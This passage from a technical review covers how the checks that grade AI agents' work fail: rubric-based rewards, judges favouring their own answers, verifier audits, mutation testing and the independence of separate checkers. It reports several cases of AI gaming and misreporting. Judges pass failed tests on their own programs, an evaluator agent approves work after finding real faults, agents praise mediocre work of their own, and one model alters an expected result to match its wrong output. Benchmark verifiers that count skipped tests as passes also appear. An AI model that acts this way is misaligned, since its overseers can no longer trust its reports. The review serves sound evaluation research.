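| Own-rubric reward only | 57.2 | 68.1% |
| Reference-rubric reward only | 56.8 | 74.6% |
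| Both | 57.9 | 73.6% |

When the model trained only on its own rubrics, its answers improved about as much as when it trained on reference rubrics. But it got worse at writing rubrics for judging other answers, while the models trained with reference rubrics got better at it. Evidently, a rubric can help a model keep track of instructions without being a good measure of quality.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gain from the own-rubric reward to greater consistency between the model's answers and its own rubrics, which rose from 60% to 72%. But the reference reward alone raised consistency to the same level. Most of the improvement over older methods may come from writing a rubric at all, since a model that trained on the reference rubrics but reasoned in the ordinary way scored only 54.0. The tasks also suit self-written rubrics, because an instruction-following prompt already states most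 of what the answer needs, whereas the prompt for the four-day week summary doesn't mention comparison groups.

### When the trained model writes the next rubrics

Mei and colleagues had a model write the rubrics for its own next round of training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 tasks with rubrics from several sources. In a separate series of rounds, the model researched the same tasks, wrote the rubrics itself and trained on them, then repeated the process twice. The table shows averages over three benchmarks of research tasks and three of expert questions.

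| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Existing benchmarks | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The model itself, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The model itself, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The model itself, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The model's own rubrics did as well as any on expert questions but brought little improvement on research tasks. Nearly all the gain came in the first round, though the rubrics changed after that. The share with numerical thresholds rose from 3.8% in the first round to 41.7% in the second, when scores on expert questions dipped.

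Mei and colleagues deliberately kept training a larger model, with 30 billion parameters. Its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. The share of answers with a score of 0 or almost exactly 1 had already risen from 5.4% to 19.5% in the third round, which was a warning sign. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its value in the previous round. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but two models are limited evidence for a general threshold.

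In this loop, the model earned reward for meeting criteria but not for writing criteria that identify better answers, so a distortion in one round's rubrics could carry over to the next. *EvoLM* (2026) gives the rubric writer a separate reward, which it earns when a fixed judge using its rubric ranks the preferred answer in a pair above the other. A trivial criterion that both answers meet doesn't help the judge rank them. This protection still depends on the preferred answer in each pair being the better one.

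In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), rubrics change along with the model during training. The share of criteria with a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%, which makes the rubrics easier to apply but doesn't show that they reward the right things.

### Missing criteria and misapplied criteria

A rubric can omit important criteria, or a judge can misapply a good rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these faults by training a small Qwen model on medical and science questions.

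The researchers looked for misapplied criteria by keeping the rubrics fixed and changing the judge that provided the reward. They used GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, in others. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Early in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model being trained had newly earned credit. By the end, all three rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

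The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They passed answers that met only some parts of a criterion, gave credit for statements that an answer only implied, and accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point. Using a better judge reduced all three. Splitting a criterion with several parts into single points should also help with the first.

Judges can also reach correct verdicts on the criteria and then ignore those verdicts when choosing an answer. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked this code but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Software that adds up the weighted verdicts would prevent this if essential criteria have enough weight.

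Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria missing from the rubric by having the same three strong judges compare answers without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

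The rubrics explain much of this, though the evidence is only a correlation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. A better judge can't fix this, because the longer answers do meet more of the criteria. The rubric needs criteria that penalize false and irrelevant statements, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but did not test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores answers on a random selection of criteria at each step, so that a model gains less from following a fixed template, but this doesn't add the missing criteria.

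### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also misapply a criterion more often when judging its own answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 models that each wrote answers and judged the answers of all 12. They first used criteria that a program can verify, so the correct verdict was known. Some were instructions from the IFEval benchmark, such as using no commas. The others were 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each one.

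They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated for each judge

(share wrongly passed in its own answers) / (average share wrongly passed in answers from other model families).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two differed from 1 by more than chance could explain. On LiveCodeBench, six judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was their own. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so its ratio compares two small error rates.

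Strong models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program may misunderstand it again as the judge, so this isn't necessarily favouritism.

The study then used HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and human-written criteria that no program can verify. It took the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After correction for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 too many. Llama 4 Maverick showed no self-preference. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, most judges again favoured answers from their own model family.

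On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced but didn't eliminate self-preference, without lowering accuracy. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. Anthropic's grader works in a separate context so that the agent's choices don't influence it. That may help, but the judges in this study also saw only the conversation and the criteria, and many still favoured their own answers.

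Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria describing a fault are scarce, and self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for these criteria. An agent that adds "makes claims the studies don't support" to its rubric therefore has more reason to let a different model apply it.

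## Testing a check before relying on it

A check can contain mistakes, so an agent should first try it on solutions it already knows to be right or wrong. The procedure below combines advice from Yin and colleagues with the methods they used to screen existing benchmarks. They did not test whether following it helps agents write better verifiers, but each step addresses a problem they found in real verifiers.

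### The audit procedure

1. Run the check on a complete correct solution and confirm that it passes.
2. Change something the task leaves open, such as the order of rows in a table, and confirm that the solution still passes.
3. Break one requirement at a time and confirm that each broken version fails.
4. Run the check twice on the same solution from the same starting state, and confirm that the verdict stays the same.
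5. Compare the check with one that always passes and one that always fails. It should get more verdicts right than either.
6. Record a crash or timeout as unresolved, not as a failure. Then fix the cause and run the check again.
7. Keep part of the budget for these tests, and run them on the final version of the check.

In one VerifierBench task, a user wants to change the location on a profile without changing the name or email address. Three models wrote verifiers for it:

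| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's verifier couldn't parse the profile as structured data, so it returned "fail". It got 18 of the 24 verdicts right, the same number as a verifier that always returns "fail". Testing it on a single correct solution would have exposed the problem.

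Claude Opus 4.8's verifier checked the new location but did not properly check that the name and email address were unchanged. To expose this flaw, the agent needs to test the verifier on a solution that sets the right location but also changes the email address. If the location were wrong too, the verifier would reject the solution for that reason, and the agent would not discover the flaw.

Counting a solution as failed when the verifier times out can make the verifier look better than it is. On a repair task in Django, Kimi K3's verifier judged nine of 15 solutions correctly and timed out on the other six, five of which were wrong. If timeouts counted as failed solutions, the verifier would appear to have judged 14 of the 15 correctly.

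The audit can also improve the payments verifier, which checks only that the monthly totals add up to the sum of all payments. If the agent moves one payment from March to April, the table is wrong but the sum is the same, so the verifier passes it and the agent learns that it needs a check on months. The audit won't expose the misread date, though, if the agent's own "correct" table contains the same mistake.

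### Faults in established benchmarks

The benchmarks that supplied VerifierBench's tasks also supplied verifiers. Yin and colleagues audited these verifiers, along with their own test solutions, using six checks that they call Verifier4Verifier:

| Check | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Replay | The verifier's verdict on every solution matches the label the researchers gave it |
| Repeatability | The same solution gets the same verdict again from the same starting state |
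| Provenance | Records link each verdict to the exact solution and version of the verifier |
| Input-label consistency | No two solutions that look identical to the verifier have opposite labels |
| Trivial baselines | The solutions expose a verifier that always passes, always fails, or accepts only the reference solution |
| Mutation testing | Changing any one of the verifier's conditions changes at least one verdict |

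When a label and a verdict disagreed, the researchers went back to the task's requirements to see which was wrong. They removed 45 of the 267 tasks because of faults in the original benchmarks:

- In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at the command line, the software that reads the results counted skipped tests as passes.
- Another Terminal-Bench verifier looked for an alert on a web page and passed the solution if the browser failed to start. A third kind of fault affected one more task, where repeated runs gave the same solution opposite verdicts.
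- Five function-calling tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules for leaving out default values.
- In three SWE-bench Verified tasks, the software misread the test output and gave full credit for an empty report, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

These removals included all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks in the collection. Most of the faults caused a missing result to be counted as a pass, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's profile verifier counted one as a failure. Recording missing results as unresolved avoids both mistakes.

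The remaining 222 tasks passed all six checks, but this doesn't prove that every label is right. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a label and a verifier can agree and both be wrong.

### Mutation testing

In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed mutation testing, a way to check tests by adding small faults to a program and seeing whether the tests fail. They assumed that programmers usually write programs that are nearly right, and that tests that catch small faults will also catch most larger ones.

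Suppose the company charges for late payments. There is no fee for the first seven days. After that the fee is 2% of the amount, with a minimum of £5 and a maximum of £50. An agent writes this function and two tests:

```
def late_fee(amount, days_late):
    if days_late <= 7:
        return 0
    fee = amount * 0.02
    if fee < 5:
        fee = 5
    if fee > 50:
        fee = 50
    return fee

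assert late_fee(1000, 3) == 0
assert late_fee(1000, 10) == 20
```

Both tests pass. Ten deliberate faults give these results:

| Original code | Faulty version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `days_late <= 7` | `days_late > 7` | Caught |
| `return 0` | `return 1` | Caught |
| `amount * 0.02` | `amount / 0.02` | Caught |
| `0.02` | `0.03` | Caught |
| `fee < 5` | `fee > 5` | Caught |
| `fee > 50` | `fee < 50` | Caught |
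| `days_late <= 7` | `days_late < 7` | Survives |
| `fee = 5` | `fee = 6` | Survives |
| `fee = 50` | `fee = 51` | Survives |
| `fee < 5` | `fee <= 5` | Survives |

The tests catch six of the ten faults. Three more would be caught by adding tests for a payment exactly seven days late, a payment small enough for the minimum fee, and one large enough for the maximum. No test can catch the last fault, because a fee of exactly £5 stays at £5 in both versions of the code. Someone has to examine the missed faults to tell a missing test from a harmless change.

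Counting the lines that the tests run is a weaker measure. Tests for the minimum and maximum fees would run every line of this function but miss the fault at seven days. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at Meta in which many of the generated tests that engineers accepted ran no new lines but caught more deliberate faults.

Mutation testing relies on a 1978 assumption that a program is nearly right, which fails when the program's author has misunderstood the task. For example, if the company meant seven working days and the author counted calendar days, even a perfect mutation score would not reveal the mistake.

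An agent can test a verifier by removing or weakening one condition at a time and checking whether any solution's verdict changes. Yin and colleagues did this 1,410 times, and each time at least one solution got a different verdict. They did not count a crash as a detected change. If no verdict changes, either the condition is redundant or the agent has not tried a solution that breaks only that condition.

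### Filtering tasks that a model wrote

People cannot easily audit every verifier when a model generates hundreds of training tasks. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) automated part of this audit. A small Llama model explored a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system, and then wrote an instruction, a verifier, an example solution and three failure cases, which are plausible attempts that should fail. The software kept a task only if all the code ran, the example solution passed and every failure case failed. Otherwise, it sent the error message back to the model for revision.

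| Requirement | Share of tasks kept |
|---|---|
| The verifier runs | 47.7% |
| The example solution also passes | 9.5% |
| The failure cases also fail | 5.2% |

To see what each requirement contributed, one of the researchers examined 50 attempts at tasks from each version of the filter. Requiring the example solution to pass removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist. But it also increased false acceptances, because a verifier that accepts anything always accepts the example.

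If five of 100 generated tasks have a verifier that accepts every solution, all five survive a filter that keeps tasks whose example solution passes. If only five of the other 95 tasks also pass, half of the surviving tasks have a useless verifier. Testing each verifier on failure cases, which it should reject, removes these tasks. With failure cases in place, there were no false acceptances among the 50 attempts, though with a sample this small the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

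Zhou and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 tasks that had passed the full filter. Its average success rate in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model invents tasks and judges its own attempts without a verifier, reached 12.9%. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because in the earlier method the model also didn't explore the environment before writing tasks. In another comparison, on calculation tasks, training on carefully made tasks with more reliable answers worked better than training on the filtered ones.

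Many false rejections remained, mostly because the instructions were incomplete. For example, an agent might be told to return "one of my latest orders" when the verifier accepts only one particular order. The example solution returns that order, so it passes.

The filter doesn't try permitted variations either. An unjustified condition goes undetected if the example solution happens to satisfy it, so the Django verifier that banned ordinary source files would have met both requirements.

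One model writes all four parts, so they can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. In the payments task, an agent that mistakenly puts the month first in dates could write a verifier and example solution that do the same, plus failure cases that omit a payment, count one twice or misread a comma. The filter would keep the task despite the date error.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 71 failed engineering simulation submissions (28.5% of the failures it analysed), the program and its reference calculations shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in the same way in its program and its expected results. In another task, it replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. A model that revises a task until it passes the filter could do the same.

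### Validating tests without a reference solution

An agent often has no solution it knows to be correct, but it can write many candidate programs and look for agreement. In CodeT, Chen and colleagues use agreement between programs and tests to choose a program. Taherkhani and colleagues use it to decide which tests to keep.

Their system, ConVerTest, has a model write the input for each test, complete the test several times and keep the most common version. Separately, the model writes candidate programs and reviews each one against the task description. The software runs the programs on the tests and groups them as CodeT does, but it scores each group differently:

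score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs).

ConVerTest uses the square root of the number of programs in a group, so group size matters less than in CodeT. If 16 programs pass one set of five tests and four programs pass another set of 12, CodeT gives the larger group 80 points and the smaller one 48. ConVerTest gives them 20 and 24, so the smaller group scores higher. It then takes a program from the highest-scoring group as a stand-in for the correct solution and discards every test that this program fails.

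Across three models and two benchmarks, this raised the share of valid tests from 51–77% to 84–91%. It kept 89–96% of the valid tests and lowered the mutation score by at most two percentage points. But if the chosen program is wrong, the system discards valid tests and keeps those that match the program's error.

*ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each model-written program is before using it to produce expected results. It has a model write 10 slow but simple programs, since simple programs are easier to get right, and runs them on 300 random inputs. For each input, it records whether each program gave the most common output. A statistical method from 1979, originally for combining the judgements of unreliable people, then estimates how often the majority is right, and how often each program agrees with the majority when it is right and disagrees when it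 is wrong.

Suppose the majority is right on 80% of inputs and a program agrees with it on 95% of those. On the other 20%, the program departs from the majority 90% of the time. Its reliability is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.94.

A program can therefore earn a high score even if it is sometimes in the minority. If no program is reliable enough, the system uses only the examples supplied with the problem. In a test with GPT-5.2 on 182 competition problems, correct code received misleading feedback an average of 14.0 times under ExeCRE, compared with 113.2 times under a standard self-correction method. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the problems with ExeCRE, 69.9% with the standard method and 62.7% without correction.

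Tests can also be compared with one another. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set aside one test, rank the programs by how many of the other tests they pass, and measure how often programs that pass the set-aside test rank above programs that fail it. Suppose programs A, B, C and D pass nine, eight, three and two of the other tests, and only A and C pass the test that was set aside. This gives four pairs of a passing and a failing program. The passing program ranks higher in three of them, so the test scores 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the simpler version of the method gives no weight to tests at or below it.

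A test can help rank programs, even if the test itself is incorrect, as long as wrong programs fail it more often than right ones. A correct test that every program passes doesn't help rank them.

Sun and colleagues tried this with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model. On HumanEval, the top-ranked program was correct for 84.1% of problems with their best version, compared with 80.5% when every test counted equally. The method was better at recognising helpful tests than harmful ones. Going by the published shares, about two thirds of the MBPP tests that favoured wrong programs still received some weight, although most of these were only slightly harmful.

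Running hundreds of tests on hundreds of programs takes a lot of computation, so Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict a test's value from the source code alone. Given the code, the existing tests and a proposed test, it predicts whether the tests will run successfully, whether the new one will run more lines, and whether it will catch more deliberately inserted faults. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 out of 1. That may be good enough to choose which tests to run first, but it is hardly good enough to accept a test without checking it. The training data also counted a test as correct if it ran without errors on the existing code, which a test that enforces a bug can do, so even a perfect prediction would not show that a test's expected result is right.

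### When agreement misleads

Most of these methods assume, as CodeT does, that correct programs give identical outputs while wrong ones fail in different ways. *UCoder* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. It fails when many programs make the same mistake. If seven of ten candidate programs wrongly put the month first in the payments file, the three correct ones look unreliable.

A date such as 17/04/2026 would crash the seven wrong programs, but ExeCRE treats crashes as missing data, so the crashes would not count against them. An agent that records an error as unresolved still has to find out why it happened.

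Judging a test by its consistency with other tests fails in a similar way. If the other tests tend to rank wrong programs above right ones, a misleading test agrees with them and gets a high score. On the 14 MBPP problems with the worst tests, no method that Sun and colleagues tried picked a correct program for more than one.

Correct programs can also produce different outputs where the task leaves a choice open, such as how to treat an empty line in the payments file. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) notes that methods requiring identical outputs can fail to find a majority if valid programs differ on a single unusual input. Its method therefore picks the program with the highest average agreement with the others across all inputs. This tolerates a few differences but does not show which behaviour the user wants. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, Taherkhani and colleagues traced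 12 to unclear or incomplete descriptions and 28 to expectations missing from the description.

A small amount of outside information can correct a mistaken majority. *BACE* (2026) checks programs against the examples supplied with each problem. If a group of programs fails them, the system lowers its confidence in those programs and in the tests that agree with them, however large the group is. For the payments table, one month's correct total from the company's accounts could be enough to rule out the seven programs that put the month first.

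## Who should write the check: shared errors and separate checkers

In the payments example, a single misreading of the date led the agent to write both a faulty function and a test that the function passed. Another author might have read 03/04/2026 as 3 April and written a test that failed, or might have made the same mistake. A separate checker therefore helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's.

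### Shared errors and leniency

A lenient checker accepts too much wrong work from everyone, while a checker that shares the author's errors may be strict with other people's work and still miss those errors. A stricter prompt can reduce leniency, but a strict checker that also assumes dates start with the month will still pass the payments table.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses the difference with a formula from research on fault-tolerant software. Let *b* be the chance that the author makes an error on a given task, and *t* the chance that the checker would miss it. Both vary from task to task. The share of tasks on which an error gets through is

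average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*).

Leniency raises the average of *t*, while shared errors raise the covariance. The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the author tends to make them.

In the earlier 100-step example, a checker that shared half of the agent's errors passed 11 wrong steps instead of two, and the covariance accounts for the extra nine. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. Here the rates are 55% and 10%, so the ratio is 5.5. A checker with no shared errors would have a ratio of 1. Mutation testing measures only the miss rate on errors from other sources, because the faults it plants don't come from the agent. Measuring the miss rate on the agent's errors requires collecting its real mistakes and running the check on them.

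### Six models judging the same wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated leniency from shared errors. Six models that can interpret images answered questions about medical images, such as which organ an image shows or which side a finding is on. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, including its own. Every judge got the same prompt in a fresh session, with nothing to reveal which model had written the answer. A statistical model estimated how lenient each judge was in general and how easily judges accepted each model's errors. Any remaining difference in acceptance came from a model judging its own answers.

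All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models. The odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. For example, a judge that would accept 60% of comparable wrong answers from other models would accept between 78% and 93% of its own. On average, the judges accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

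Checking an answer by solving the problem again was worse than asking whether the answer was right. Re-solving accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the set of questions, while asking directly accepted 68% to 76%. This is probably because the models repeated their mistakes. When they answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

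Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. In their method, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, then turns the disagreement between the two into a question about one visible detail. A fresh session checks the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and the original answer stands only if the observation supports it. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers to about 40%, but the published averages imply that acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 84% to 62%. When models revised their answers over five rounds, ordinary self-checking lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. The new method left it at 41.3%, so it prevented the decline without correcting many answers.

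The size of the effect may be different for code. These were small open models, and five of them accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. Looking at an image again provides no new evidence, whereas running a program produces a result that the model didn't make up. But the expected result still comes from the model, so a second session that reads the payments file may put the month first again. GPT-5 also tended to pass failed tests for its own programs, as described in the section on rubrics, which suggests that the effect extends to code.

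Results for stronger models are less clear. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts labelled 1,860 steps in solutions to competition problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model then judged the steps of all three. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. This could be the effect that Jin and colleagues measured, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 was lenient with all three models, marking nearly every step as correct. The study has no statistical correction that could separate these causes.

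### How much a second model adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models as both solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. They imagine a solver that keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. They therefore define

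verifier gain = precision − solver's accuracy.

In the 100-step example, the gain is 97% − 80% = 17 percentage points, or only 4 if the check shares half of the agent's errors. The definition assumes unlimited attempts, but it predicted the improvement well even when Lu and colleagues allowed at most ten. It doesn't count harm from false rejections, because a solver in this setting tries again instead of changing correct work.

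Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked those of another model in its family, and most when the answers came from a different family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. More accurate solvers were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they didn't gain more from checking their own answers, and they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family.

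Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were, by converting the text into vectors and comparing them. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This held even among models from different families, where gains fell as similarity rose. A likely explanation is that a verifier works through the problem and compares its result with the solver's answer. If it reasons like the solver, it often reaches the same wrong answer and accepts the solver's answer because the two match. The evidence is a correlation among 12 fairly small models, so other features that similar models share could contribute.

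Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work, possibly because they had already checked it while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Once a model has corrected the errors it can notice, it is mostly left with errors it would miss on another check.

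Part of this pattern, though, comes from how much room each solver has to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. When a strong model checks solvers from other families, many of them are weaker than it is, so they have more to gain and their mistakes may be more obvious. The large gains across families therefore don't show that a weaker model could improve a strong one just by coming from a different family.

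Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. None of the nine sets involved programming, and the verifiers gave verdicts instead of writing tests.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. Some engineers proposed using a second version to test the first on many inputs, treating agreement as evidence that both were right. Both methods assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

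*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, with a thoroughly tested 28th program supplying the right answers.

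Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear and an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

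Knight and Leveson also warned that they had tested only one application, and that their result did not make N-version programming useless. Some of the method's proponents attacked the study anyway. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed their work.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, rather than the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

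Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. They were meant to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, for example, the circle through them is enormous, but a circle only as wide as the distance between the outer two may contain them all. The mistake occurred in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs from several agent systems. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

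Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three, which reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The vote corrects one program's error if the other two don't share it, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. For the same reason, a second program can be a useful check even when errors are correlated, as long as its author understood the geometry.

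In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of majority voting on 224 programming problems with 12 models. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means passing every test on every problem. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so having the same model write a second version in Rust adds little protection.

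### Degrees of separation

The options below run from least to most separate. Each one removes some of what the author and the checker share.

| Checker | What changes | Shared errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same session | Nothing | Any misreading, wrong assumption or gap in knowledge |
| The same model, in a fresh session | The checker doesn't see the earlier reasoning | Misreadings and mistakes that the model tends to repeat |
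| Another model from the same family | Size or version, and some of the training | Errors from common training data and methods |
| A model from another family | Developer, training methods and some of the data | Widespread misconceptions, and mistakes on ambiguous or difficult parts of the task |
| A compiler, proof checker or similar tool | The verdict follows fixed rules instead of a model's judgement | Errors in the requirements given to the tool, and anything it doesn't check |

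A fresh session prevents the checker from continuing an argument it has already begun. But Jin and colleagues used fresh sessions throughout, so fresh sessions don't remove the dependence they measured. The session also has to start from the user's original request. If the agent passes on a summary that describes the dates as month first, the checker starts with the same misreading. Ghanem points out that people can lose their independence in the same way if they read a machine's verdict before forming their own.

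If two models come from different companies, that is weak evidence that they make different errors, because companies train on much of the same public text and code, and some models learn from other models' outputs. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio of miss rates for each pair of author and checker, and measuring it again whenever either model changes.

An agent may have to choose between a strong checker that resembles it and a weaker one that doesn't. In the 100-step example, the check that shared half of the agent's errors missed 11 of the 20. A weaker checker that missed 30% of errors from any source would miss six. It would do worse than the similar checker only if it missed more than 55%. It might also reject more correct work. In Ghanem's formula, the weaker checker has a higher average *t* but no covariance.

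Compilers, proof checkers and similar tools don't learn from text, so they don't tend to repeat a model's mistakes. However, they can only catch some kinds of error. A compiler can find a missing variable, but it accepts the mistaken March 4 because that is a valid date. A proof checker can establish that a function follows its specification, but if the agent wrote a specification that puts the month first, a function with the same error will pass. These tools are best for properties that someone can state without interpreting the user's wishes, such as never reading outside a block of memory. Ghanem concludes that requirements have to come from whoever the software is for, so the company would have to supply them for the payments table.

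### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system that builds whole applications with three agents, all running Claude. The engineer had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in design, where no test could prove them wrong, so the system uses a separate agent to evaluate the work. In the table above, this evaluator counts as a fresh session of the same model, but it can also operate the finished application in a browser, which gives it evidence beyond the code and the generating agent's account of it.

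The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It is supposed to be ambitious about features but leave out technical details, because a wrong detail would spread through the later work. The generator then builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviews its own work before handing it over. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, and tests the database and the interfaces between programs. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a description of the faults.

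Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. One agreement, for a level editor in a game-making program, had 27 criteria. Because the agents set these criteria before any code exists, the generator can't copy the expected results from the behaviour of its own program. However, two sessions of the same model could agree on a wrong criterion, such as counting a payment dated 03/04/2026 in March when the date means 3 April.

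At first, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in unusual cases. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote the prompt to prevent them. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, although the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

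The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. This fits the distinction between leniency and shared errors. An engineer can prompt an evaluator not to excuse faults it has found, but can use a prompt to correct a shared misreading only after someone has noticed it. The engineer's judgement was the outside reference, both here and in an earlier version of the system for web design, where the engineer gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores.

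The engineer tested the system by asking for a program for making retro video games, once from a single agent and once from all three. Both runs used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents' program produced playable games, though a character could overlap with a platform and one level had a wall too high to jump. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much.

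This case report describes one run of each version, judged by the engineer who built the system. The comparison was not controlled, because the three-agent version also had a planner, a much longer specification and a far larger budget, any of which could explain the difference in results. A fairer test would give a single agent the same specification and budget, and would repeat both versions on many tasks.

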